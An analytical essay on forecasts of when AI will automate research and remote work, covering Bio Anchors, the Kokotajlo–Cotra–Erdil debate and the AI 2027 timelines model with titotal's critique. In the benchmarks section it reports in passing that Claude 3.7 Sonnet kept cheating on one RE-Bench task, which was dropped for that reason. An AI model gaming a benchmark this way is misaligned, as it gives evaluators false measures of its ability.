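The gap was around twelve orders of magnitude. With $R=10^{12}$, growth of 3.6 times a year means a wait of 22 years, and growth of 10.7 times a year means 12. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the lower rate is roughly what Cotra expected and the higher one is roughly what happened. (In Cotra's own version growth slows in later decades, so the median came out in the early 2050s.)

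Most of the error came from one input, the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency roughly tripled each year. That explains about three-quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. Cotra based the estimate mainly on a paper by Hernandez and Brown, who found that matching AlexNet, an early image classifier, took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra then assumed an even slower rate, because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative AI that doesn't exist yet. Later research showed that the apparent rate varies tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and researchers had already found most of the savings, while efficiency at the frontier was rising much faster.

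Cotra had said that this was the part of the model she had researched least. Many critics focused instead on the biological comparisons, which matter little, because the model's dates barely change when only the most plausible comparison is kept. Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, which adds AI's own contribution to AI research, had a median of 2043. With the measured growth rates, it gives 2030. Cotra's original model gave less than a 10% chance to dates that early, partly because, as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out, she had entered fixed values for quantities such as algorithmic efficiency. Using a range of values would have made early dates more probable.

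A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested a less flattering explanation: social pressure had more or less settled the answer in advance. If so, Cotra would have offset a better figure for algorithms by adjusting something else. This can't be tested, but Cotra soon changed her answer, and by 2022 her median was 2040.

### Where Kokotajlo and Cotra differed

By 2023 both Kokotajlo and Cotra expected the first transformative AI to be a large language model turned into an agent, with a lot of tinkering. Kokotajlo thought it would take a few orders of magnitude less computation than Cotra did.

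One reason they disagreed was how much training they thought AI would need on long tasks. Balancing a broom gives feedback in under a second, while running a company gives it over months, and Cotra's original model had put most of its weight on the idea that AI needs far more training for tasks with slow feedback. Kokotajlo expected AI to learn mostly from short tasks. He imagined 100 trillion datapoints of short-range prediction, plus 100 million tasks of a million seconds each (about 12 days). If a datapoint is about a second of experience, adding the long tasks only doubles the total. Making all 100 trillion datapoints long tasks would take a million times as much experience as the short tasks alone.

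Kokotajlo then asked what kept GPT-4 from doing the job of a remote OpenAI engineer at ten times human speed. It could already code fairly well, and he couldn't see a gap that would take ten years, or 10,000 times the training compute, to close. Habryka objected that such an AI would not make chips arrive sooner. Kokotajlo replied that about half of past progress had come from better algorithms, and that OpenAI's work on those could go roughly ten times faster.

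Cotra accepted a good deal of this but expected a slower ramp-up, for several reasons. Language models were still poor at learning new things from their prompts. When GPT-3 worked out from a few examples that it should translate English into French, it already knew both languages and had learned only which task to do. GPT-4 was better but still far below people. Models also behaved erratically on strange or hostile inputs, much as the vision systems in self-driving cars had for years. And useful products had arrived later than she expected, with 2023 bringing roughly what she had pictured for 2021. She didn't think any of these problems was fatal, but each might require a larger model or more work, and almost any surprise lengthens a forecast of only four years.

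For another three or four years, companies could enlarge their training runs by spending more, but after that they would have to wait for new data centers and chip factories. Cotra gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to replace the remote jobs before this easy growth ran out, and Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. A modest disagreement about how much computation was needed therefore moved a lot of probability across that point, and made the two medians look further apart than the underlying views. The odds at 25% and 50% differ by only a factor of three, and Cotra noted how hard it is to argue for one over the other.

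Both Cotra and Erdil thought Kokotajlo had left too little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than expected even after allowing for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo answered that the law is about people planning a series of steps, and that nobody halves the slope of a steady trend in computing or solar power to be safe. He had applied the law where he thought it belonged. He could picture AGI in 2025, so he doubled the wait and got 2027. The distinction is fair, but it covers only part of the forecast, because the amount of computing power an automated engineer needs doesn't follow a trend line as computing power itself does.

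### Erdil's doubts about the model

Erdil gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think Davidson's version had captured all or most of what mattered. If it hadn't, he saw no other clear route to AGI and thought the wait could be very long. He gave a one-in-three chance that AGI would take more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175.

A forecaster can half agree with Cotra in this way and still have a median three times as far off. Cotra put about 15% on a world as slow as Erdil's median one or slower, which implies roughly 85% on arrival within 40 years. If Erdil gives her view half the weight, and his own median is 40 years, then the other half of his view must give only about 15% by then:

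$$0.5\times 0.85+0.5\times 0.15=0.5$$

Erdil stopped at half partly because he distrusted arguments with wild conclusions, such as a thousandfold rise in humanity's energy use within 10 or 20 years. He thought people could tell compelling stories both for and against them. Kokotajlo thought the wildness of a conclusion was a poor guide compared with models and debates. Erdil also distrusted his own judgment. He had once thought the evolutionary comparison in Biological Anchors was a solid upper bound, then realized he had missed a correction, which turned out not to matter but could have.

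They also read history differently. Cotra thought the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had forecast AI from computing power, was "looking super good". As Erdil understood it, Moravec had predicted in 1988 that AI would match the brain by about 2010. If AI reached that level in 2037, it would have taken 49 years instead of 22.

In Erdil's median world, companies scale up training for another five to ten years and then run into supply limits. AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in perhaps five years, and in ten years individual AI labs earn around $30 billion a year. The systems are valuable but have bizarre gaps (GPT-4 reportedly couldn't play tic-tac-toe), so AI becomes a large industry without transforming the economy. Erdil thinks even perfect digital copies of a productive worker would take some years to be widely adopted, maybe as many as ten.

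Kokotajlo asked why the remaining engineering should then take 30 more years rather than 3 or 300. Erdil said that his median was essentially the betting odds he would accept on intuition. He could rule out 300 years as implausible, given how much computing power would exist by then, but the weakest point in his case was that he had no mechanism to explain why the date should be 2065 in particular.

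### What would have changed their minds

Erdil said he would move substantially, toward something like Cotra's dates, if an AI trained on platform and adventure games then became decent at a first-person shooter within an hour of play. The same result would have moved Cotra toward Kokotajlo's dates. Kokotajlo didn't think it mattered much, because he expected AI to speed up research even without that ability.

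Cotra partly agreed with him on this. People evolved to hunt on the savannah and now run companies, and she doubted that AI would soon generalize that far. But she thought developers could train AI directly on machine-learning research, giving it instincts for code as specialized as a grizzly bear's for catching salmon. Such a system could speed up AI research despite awkward gaps that would take time to fill.

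Kokotajlo also wrote a six-stage scenario ending in AGI in 2026, and each of them gave the chance of AGI by 2027 if events had followed the scenario up to each stage:

| Stage reached | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a better model that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Late 2024: a widely used general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
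| Early 2025: a larger model that plays some games decently at first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Late 2025: an AI coworker that about doubles lab researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI that does basically all the research at its developer | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| Late 2026: superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Over the four stages up to the coworker stage, Kokotajlo's odds rise by a factor of 9, Cotra's by 12 and Erdil's by about 7. The three forecasters took those stages as evidence of similar strength, and they stayed apart because they had started with different odds. At the next stage, the odds only double for Kokotajlo and Cotra but rise 44-fold for Erdil.

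That jump surprised Cotra, since an AI that can do machine-learning research can't necessarily do everything else. But Erdil had pictured an AI running the whole lab. He said that if it did only the research, he would raise his 30% slightly or not at all. So the three disagreed about what automated AI research would lead to, which the original question about remote jobs had not revealed.

Kokotajlo later explained that the scenario was a thought experiment set a year earlier than his median forecast. Events have moved more slowly than the scenario. In November 2026, METR found that development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast, mostly thanks to AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). That resembles the scenario's coworker stage, about a year late.

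### How the three forecasts moved

Cotra wrote under the dialogue that her timelines had become "substantially shorter" by about the start of 2025. After the debate, she had helped fund benchmarks of tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected AI to master them in 2026, but it was on course to do so by early 2025. She had also expected an assistant that could book flights and restaurants to come before AI could handle hour-long coding tasks, but no such assistant worked well enough for her to use. She told Kokotajlo that if it had arrived too, her timelines would have matched his. Kokotajlo gave little weight to the lack of such an assistant because he expected good ones only a year or two before superintelligence.

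Cotra's short-range forecasts have a mixed record. For 2025 she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about AI revenue, according to her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Earlier she had made nearly the opposite mistake, expecting products too soon. In January 2026 she predicted that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, using a rule of thumb of two doublings a year taken from the long-run trend. The pace of 2025 alone would have given 54 hours. Her post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) explains why the forecast looked too low within weeks. METR, where she now works, estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, then lowered that to about 12 in March after correcting a bug. Her new guess for the end of 2026 was over 100 hours.

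The same post gives a new answer to the old question about short and long tasks. One person has to debug a failing test while holding the whole problem in mind, but a month-long software project can be split into pieces. If most long projects are bundles of shorter ones, AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might work on projects of any size, with some AIs managing others. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated in 2026, meaning that the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed.

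That milestone differs from the one from 2023. Cotra points out in *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026) that a change of definition can double or triple the median for someone whose timelines are a few years long. By November she was writing in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year.

Erdil has moved the furthest in years. AI won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad 20 months after the debate, against his guess of five years, and a commenter calculated that OpenAI's revenue was on course to reach $30 billion in about three years instead of ten. Erdil took the revenue seriously and, in a comment on the dialogue, cut his median wait from 40 years to 30. He did not cut it by half or more, because progress on coherence over long contexts and on acting independently had stayed about where he expected.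 Yet in April 2025 he gave about 20 years for the full automation of remote work. The two figures date from about the same time and differ by a decade, so the median was probably never very firm. (In *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* his range is 2055–2060, but that is for economic growth in the United States above 5%.)

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Patel (2026) reports that by November 2026 Erdil was at Google DeepMind and had a median of 2040 for full automation. Kokotajlo, whose median had moved later and then back again, thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. The gap between their forecasts had been about 38 years. Allowing for the different milestones, it is now roughly 13, almost entirely because Erdil's forecast moved earlier.

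### The case for long timelines

Erdil (2025) gave the fullest argument in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, written when his median was still about 2045. He writes that arguments for short timelines usually extrapolate a trend, but that no benchmark measures the ability to automate remote work. He prefers to use revenue, especially that of the chipmaker NVIDIA, and asks when it would reach $20 trillion a year, his rough figure for global wages for work that can be done remotely. That would take seven or eight years if revenue kept growing exponentially, but growth that fast usually slows. Revenue at internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, and its growth slowed tenfold after the dotcom crash.

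The date depends heavily on how much slowing to expect. Suppose revenue has to double seven more times and the next doubling takes a year:

| Growth rate after each doubling | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7 years |
| 30% lower | 26 years |
| Halved, as in linear growth | 127 years |

Erdil thinks the middle row is the most plausible. He says the conclusion that timelines run to decades doesn't depend on the exact figure, but a small enough slowdown would not support it. If growth falls 10% at each doubling, the same seven doublings take about 10 years.

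His second argument concerns the cost of running AI. Computers beat people by a factor of billions at arithmetic, about a thousand at translation and less than ten at the research tasks that AI agents do. AI's advantage shrinks as it takes on work that evolution has had longer to make the brain good at. Erdil therefore assumes that AI will at first need at least as much computation as the brains it replaces. At $10^{15}$ operations a second per brain, all of NVIDIA's data-center chips at the end of 2024 had the capacity of about four million brains. If prices keep falling and the world spends $10 trillion a year on computing, total capacity in 20 years will be about ten times that of all human brains.

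This is Erdil's own biological anchor, and Kokotajlo's old objection that the brain is a poor guide to what AI needs applies to it too. It also counts workers without allowing for much faster or cleverer ones, and a few researchers who think 50 times as fast might achieve what no number of average ones could. Erdil accepts that AI has advantages, such as training once and running many copies. But he noted that in 2025 AI earned only about $10,000 a year per top-end chip, close to world output per person, and that earnings per chip had not risen since ChatGPT's release.

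Neither argument holds if AI can rapidly improve itself on existing chips, which Erdil calls a software-only singularity. In 2025 he gave three reasons to doubt that this will happen. A researcher's job is messier than writing code, so automating it shouldn't be much easier than automating remote work in general. Experiments need computing power and data as well as ideas. And many important algorithmic improvements only work, and only show up, at large scale. He gave about a 10% chance of a tenfold acceleration of this kind within a decade.

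In November 2026 he told Patel that it was 10–20% likely within three years. The wording differs a little from his earlier forecast, but his probability had risen even though the window was two-thirds shorter. That is a bigger change of mind than moving a median from 2045 to 2040. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. He expects AI's present weaknesses, including its need for so much data, to disappear fairly quickly after AI takes over AI research. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a feedback loop is still too weak.

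Other sceptics doubt AI's economic impact more than the technology itself. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add roughly 1.5% to GDP over ten years, according to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*, because firms have to redesign how they work before they gain much. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in a July 2026 keynote, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that no lab milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He made an exception for some future discontinuity, such as AI improving itself, which is what Kokotajlo forecasts. Cotra (2026) observes in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that many people now expect AGI very soon but expect AI to transform the physical world only much later.

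The best recent evidence for longer timelines comes from AI's performance on real work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, from graphic design to planning research, and the best two models averaged 65%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google released about their internal use of AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario or METR's trend implied. Both results make it hard to believe Kokotajlo's 2023 median forecast that AI would be able to do 99% of remote jobs by the end of 2027.

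They are evidence against an early takeoff in AI research only if Erdil is right that research is about as hard to automate as everything else. Kokotajlo argued in 2023 that labs would use automated engineers long before the wider economy did, and would use them to fix the remaining problems. Patel now partly agrees. He had spent a year and a half arguing that models' poor ability to learn limits their usefulness, and he still maintains this in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), but he expects superintelligence by 2030.

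Erdil predicts that AI in 2027 will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games store. This is close to the test he accepted in 2023. But if developers train the AI on thousands of similar games, its success will be weak evidence of transfer. Erdil has said he would change his mind if an AI learned an unfamiliar kind of game in an hour.

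## The AI 2027 timelines model and its main critic

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published the AI 2027 scenario, along with a timelines model and the code to run it. The model provided a quantitative defense of Kokotajlo's expectation that AI would soon automate AI research. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when the leading AI company would first have a superhuman coder (SC). Nikola Jurkovic was then a part-time intern at METR.

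A superhuman coder (SC) can do any coding that an AI company's best engineer does, but it needn't be able to choose which experiments are worth running. With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 copies for each of its human research engineers, and each copy would finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The forecast assumes no catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or supply shortage.

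### Time horizon extension

Lifland and Jurkovic built two versions of the model. The simpler one, time horizon extension, carries METR's trend forward until AI can handle tasks long enough for an SC. (In the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the group defended straight lines on graphs as a good place for a forecast to start.) These were the main inputs, with 80% ranges in brackets:

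| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon in early 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon an SC needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Current doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that growth is exponential | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that it is superexponential | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that it is subexponential | 10% | 10% |
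| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| How much an SC speeds up algorithmic progress | 8.5 times (2.5 to 40) | 5.5 times (2 to 20) |

Horizons are measured in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours. For each simulated future, the program draws a value from each range and calculates how many doublings separate 15 minutes from the required horizon. It converts the doublings into months and adds the time needed to reach the required speed and cost. It then shortens the total to account for AI helping with AI research, and subtracts about another month because companies' internal models are better than those the public has seen. Thousands of runs produce a distribution of dates, and the median was in 2027 for both forecasters.

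Lifland and Jurkovic agreed on 2027 despite disagreeing by a factor of about 80 on the time horizon a superhuman coder (SC) would need. Lifland thought an SC would need to handle six-month projects in real work. He raised that to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones and the people METR timed often didn't know the code. On issues in METR's own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew it. Jurkovic pointed out that the people METR timed managed only about a 90-minute horizon, so an AI might overtake human engineers long before it could do ten-year tasks. They interpreted benchmark results quite differently, but this barely affected the model's output.

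### The arithmetic of superexponential growth

The explanation lies in the superexponential runs. In those, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $T$ and each later one is shorter by a fraction $e$, then $n$ doublings take

$$t_n=T+T(1-e)+T(1-e)^2+\dots+T(1-e)^{n-1}=\frac{T\left(1-(1-e)^n\right)}{e}$$

As $n$ grows, $(1-e)^n$ shrinks toward zero and the total approaches $T/e$, which doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the required one. With $T=4.5$ months and $e=0.1$, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Any required horizon, however long, is therefore reached before the end of 2028, even without AI speeding up research.

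In exponential growth the wait is simply $nT$, with no limit. The table gives the months needed to reach Lifland's ten-year horizon from several starting points, using his central values and leaving out all the other adjustments:

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 15 seconds | 22.2 | 100 | 41 |
| 15 milliseconds | 32.2 | 145 | 43 |
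| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 | 45 |

Halving the starting horizon means one more doubling is needed. Under exponential growth, that always adds 4.5 months. Under superexponential growth, the extra doubling comes at the end of the series, where doublings are shortest, and starting from 15 minutes it adds about 0.8 months. For the same reason, superexponential growth shrinks the disagreement between the two forecasters. Moving from Jurkovic's required horizon to Lifland's adds 28 months under exponential growth and less than 8 under superexponential growth.

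However, the date is very sensitive to $T$ and $e$. Across the model's 80% range for $T$, the limit runs from 25 to 90 months. If each doubling were 5% shorter instead of 10%, the limit would double to 90 months, and at 15% it would fall to 30. In April 2025, the model fixed this reduction at 10% in every superexponential run.

A 45% chance of superexponential growth largely determines the median. If all the superexponential runs finished early, only one in eleven of the others would have to finish as early for half of all runs to do so. Peter Johnson, who analyzed the code in detail that spring, complained that such an important assumption appeared only in a table.

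### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the second version, benchmarks-and-gaps. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR had scored both people and models. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks, dropping one because models could succeed at it by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cheating on it. Human experts had a median score of 0.66 after eight hours, and the best AI scored about 0.6. The forecasters counted 1.5 as saturation, which is roughly what the best human could average.

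An AI that saturates RE-Bench still can't do an engineer's job, so the forecasters listed what it would lack and guessed how many months of progress, at the 2024 rate, each gap would take to close. Two professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch also gave estimates. These are the medians:

| Gap to close after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
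| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working from vague instructions, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The program adds the gaps to the date when AI saturates RE-Bench, assuming some correlation between them. It then shortens the total to account for AI's help with research. It also halves the growth rate of computing power starting in 2029, when companies may struggle to keep raising their spending. The median was 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Superexponential growth matters less here because the horizon has to double only about five times, and five shrinking doublings take 18% less time than five equal ones.

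FutureSearch expected the horizon gap to close faster than the other forecasters did, but its overall date was later, mainly because of gaps with hardly any data, such as working without tests. Lifland was uncertain about that gap in his notes. He saw no great obstacle for an AI that had already mastered long projects, but progress on easily checked benchmarks had repeatedly surprised him while the practical effects fell short of what he expected.

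A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objected to the whole approach because people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires and tend to find new gaps after AI closes the old ones. The reply was that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the goal, although people admittedly once thought chess would require general intelligence. The model allows for such gaps in its "anything else" row, which ranges from 3 to 14.7 months.

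### titotal's case against the curve

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model, after corresponding with Lifland about it. The AI Futures Project replied briefly at the time and published a longer reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, late that year.

The criticism mainly targeted the superexponential curve. Lifland and Jurkovic had offered three arguments for it, plus a fourth that they themselves doubted. The doubling time METR measured had fallen from about 7 months over 2019–2025 to about 3.5 months since 2024. For people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. And companies had been releasing models sooner after training them, which supposedly meant the true trend was steeper than the public one.

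titotal answered that the recent speedup rested on a few data points and might be a blip, or a move to a faster but steady exponential. Long tasks might be especially hard for language models, because the internet has far more tutorials for short ones. The argument about release delays pointed the wrong way. If GPT-4 sat finished for seven months and a later model for only one, the two were finished six months further apart than their release dates suggest, so real progress was slower than it looked.

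The AI Futures Project accepted the correction about release delays and removed the argument. It also agreed that the recent speedup was not strong evidence and that its reasoning had been underdeveloped. But it concluded that 45% had been too low, for two reasons. First, METR's scale measures tasks by how long people take to do them, so an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. Second, very long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, while short ones depend on scattered bits of specialized knowledge. An AI that can do thousand-year tasks should therefore need little extra to do two-thousand-year ones.

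titotal pressed on this last point. With the model's central values, the horizon would go from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks. Computing power, data and staff hardly change in five weeks, and the model counts AI's own contribution to research separately, so it is unclear what would cause such a jump.

The argument from infinite horizons shows at most that growth must eventually become faster than exponential. It doesn't show that this happens before AI reaches the horizon a superhuman coder needs, or that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Lifland checked the second assumption by estimating how hard successive doublings would be, without looking at what his answers would imply for the curve. His estimates suggested that the model's curve was too aggressive at short horizons. He kept its general form because he couldn't find a better one that was equally simple.

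METR's data can't settle the shape of the curve. titotal fitted two curves to the data, each with three parameters, and the fits were almost equally good. By 2030, one curve gives an infinite time horizon and the other gives a few months. The AI Futures Project said it liked this demonstration and would happily have published it on its own blog. Both sides therefore accept that the data are inconclusive, but they disagree about what to believe in the meantime.

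### A forecast that hardly depended on present ability

Like Johnson, titotal objected that the model's forecast depended too little on what AI could already do. A Reddit user had run the model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035 because the runs with exponential growth took much longer to reach one. A 2026 date is implausible if AI starts out able to do only 15 nanoseconds' worth of human work.

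Lifland at first defended this behavior, then agreed that part of it was unreasonable. He ultimately argued that nobody should change the starting horizon without also changing the initial doubling time. If doublings get faster as the horizon grows, an AI with a much shorter horizon would be at an earlier, slower point on the curve. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. An AI with a 15-millisecond horizon is about 16 doublings behind one with a 15-minute horizon, so its next doubling should take about two years instead of 4.5 months. This moves the limit from under four years away to about 20.

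That answer is consistent, and it resolves the nanosecond example. It also means that the data affect the superexponential runs almost entirely through the current doubling time. Lifland and Jurkovic set that at 4.5 months by weighing a long-run figure of 7 months against recent figures of 3.5 and 2.5. Had they used the long-run figure, the limit would have been 70 months away instead of 45. In his May 2025 update, Lifland made superexponential growth less likely at first and more likely at longer horizons, which fits his reasoning better.

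### The graph and the fit

The scenario's website illustrated the forecast with a curve rising through METR's data points. titotal found that the model had not generated this curve. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The graph also omitted the two earliest AI systems in METR's data and showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, the blogger who helped write the scenario, had meanwhile shared versions of the graph and pointed out that new AI systems fell on the curve.

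The project apologized. Lifland had meant to replace the sketch with real model output but ran out of time. Months later he found that the curve didn't match its caption either, because the code shortened each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon. The project added that a typical run of the model showed lower horizons in 2025 than the sketch did, so the forecast would have looked even better if the new results had been compared with the right curve. That may be so, but people who saw the graph couldn't have known this, and they took agreement with a hand-made curve as a successful prediction by the model.

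The dispute about RE-Bench was more about judgment than error. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, which put saturation in 2026. Data from the early part of such a curve can't determine its ceiling, so they assumed one of about 2.0. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fit implied that AI was already close to its maximum and would never reach 1.5. titotal also found that the simulation didn't use the fitted curve, but a range of dates that each forecaster had typed in.

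The project had good reason to reject titotal's free fit, which put the ceiling near 0.5 even though reference solutions to the tasks already scored 1.0. Lifland was also entitled to widen a range that looked too narrow. Jurkovic's range is harder to defend. The write-up gives one reason for departing from the fit: early 2025 had passed without a new record, so the curve was probably a little too fast. That is a reason to expect saturation later, but Jurkovic's range ran from August 2025 to November 2026, earlier at both ends than the fit's range of early 2026 to early 2027. titotal had said that the write-up omitted the forecasters' ranges and called the omission a falsehood, but withdrew the charge after finding them there.

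The AI Futures Project eventually agreed that the RE-Bench step had little point and left it out of the replacement model of December 2025. According to the project, full automation of coding comes three to five years later in the new model than in the old one.

### Mistakes and priors

The most consequential coding error was in the allowance for AI speeding up AI research. Let $x$ be the fraction of the progress toward an SC that is already complete, $v_0$ the speedup at the start and $v_1$ the speedup from an SC. The code used

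$$v(x)=v_0\left(\frac{v_1}{v_0}\right)^{x}$$

when Lifland had intended

$$v(x)=1+(v_0-1)\left(\frac{v_1-1}{v_0-1}\right)^{x}$$

With $v_0=1.1$ and $v_1=8.5$, the speedup halfway to a superhuman coder (SC) was 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. titotal noticed the problem by running the equation backward in time. The equation gave a speedup of about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down. The intended formula never gives a speedup below 1, and Jurkovic believed that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster.

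The size of the effect can be worked out from Lifland's central values. Algorithms account for half of progress in the model and computing power for the other half, so only half of the total speeds up. In months, again leaving out the other adjustments:

| Growth of the horizon | No help from AI | As coded | As intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 73 | 38 | 48 |
| Superexponential | 37 | 19 | 24 |

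The full simulation gave a similar result, with the median moving about nine months later. The table also supports another of titotal's complaints, that the "exponential" runs were not exponential in calendar time because AI's help made them speed up too. The project added a note to the write-up explaining this.

After the correction, the superexponential curve fit METR's past data much better than before, and the exponential curve fit it worse. The AI Futures Project admitted that this was partly luck, because nobody had checked the model against past data before publishing it.

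Other changes, which Lifland and Jurkovic list in an appendix, had already moved the time horizon model in May. All of them came from Johnson or took their inspiration from him:

| Change | Effect on Lifland's median |
|---|---|
| Letting new discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones | 13 months later |
| Making superexponential growth likelier at longer horizons | 5 months later |
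| Adding uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 months later |
| Raising software's share from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier |
| Adding uncertainty about how fast doublings shorten | 1 month later |

Lifland estimated each effect from a separate set of runs, so the effects don't add up exactly. Together they moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029, and fixing the coding error then moved it to November 2029. The chance of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The project paid Johnson and titotal $500 each.

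The coding error accounts for a third of the 27-month shift. The largest single item was an omission, which Lifland was willing to correct as soon as someone pointed it out. The revision kept the superexponential curve, on which titotal had spent the most effort, and raised its probability. Lifland estimated in June that someone confident that the horizon would not grow superexponentially on its own would find an SC by the end of 2027 much less likely, though still more than 10% likely. This part of the disagreement is about priors, so debugging would not remove it.

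In his first reply, Lifland wrote that titotal's points would not significantly move the group's overall median. He later crossed that out and wrote that they plausibly would.

### Whether to publish a weak model

titotal's broader objection was that nobody should base life decisions on such a model. In physics, a model earns trust by having a strong theoretical basis or by matching data, and this one had neither. titotal drew six curves that a determined forecaster could defend, with dates for a superhuman coder ranging from within a year to never. The advice that followed was to make plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. titotal declined to offer a rival forecast, on the grounds that it would only encourage overconfidence.

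The AI Futures Project answered that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone who starts law school is betting that legal careers will last long enough to repay the cost, even if they never put a number on it. The choice is between intuition alone and intuition with a model, and the project holds that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone." Publishing a model also lets others see where a forecast comes from and correct it. And because a model makes predictions about the next year or two, its users can tell sooner whether it is wrong.

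Other readers argued that a bad model can be worse than none if its precision gives it authority that a hunch would not have. One commenter cited *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that politicians used to justify austerity in Europe before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. Another argued that a forecaster who can give no reason for preferring a median of 40 to one of 50 should report both. That approach would have suited this model, because varying $e$ between 5% and 15% puts the limit somewhere between 30 and 90 months away, a range that a single median of August 2027 does not show. The project partly showed the spread by printing FutureSearch's date of 2032 beside its own dates.

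The model's history mostly supports publishing it. The team had sent the timelines write-up to people reviewing the scenario, but believed that almost none of them had read it, and no reviewer raised titotal's objections. Strangers with the code found the problems within about three months. If Kokotajlo had published only his intuitions, they would have had no formulas to check. The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as proof that work like this needs traditional peer review, while Mowshowitz replied that titotal's post was the peer review.

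How much the errors mattered depends on what someone uses the forecast for. A 30% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 calls for much the same action as a 55% chance if a government is deciding whether to prepare for them at all, but the difference might matter to a person choosing between two careers. titotal advised preparing for extreme uncertainty but never said how likely a superhuman coder was by a given year, which makes the advice hard to apply. Equal odds for each of the next thousand years would also be extreme uncertainty, and would justify ignoring AI altogether.

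The scenario also depended less on the model than many readers supposed. As late as 2026, the interviewer in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* asked how far the story illustrated the numerical forecasts. By Kokotajlo's account, the team first chose 2027 because it was his own median for AGI, which rested partly on a crude early version of benchmarks-and-gaps. The later modeling helped push that median to 2028. He said the team would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible, so the model served mainly as a check. The check was less reliable because the team also chose the parameters, and Lifland acknowledged that he had probably unintentionally tuned some of them toward what he already believed.

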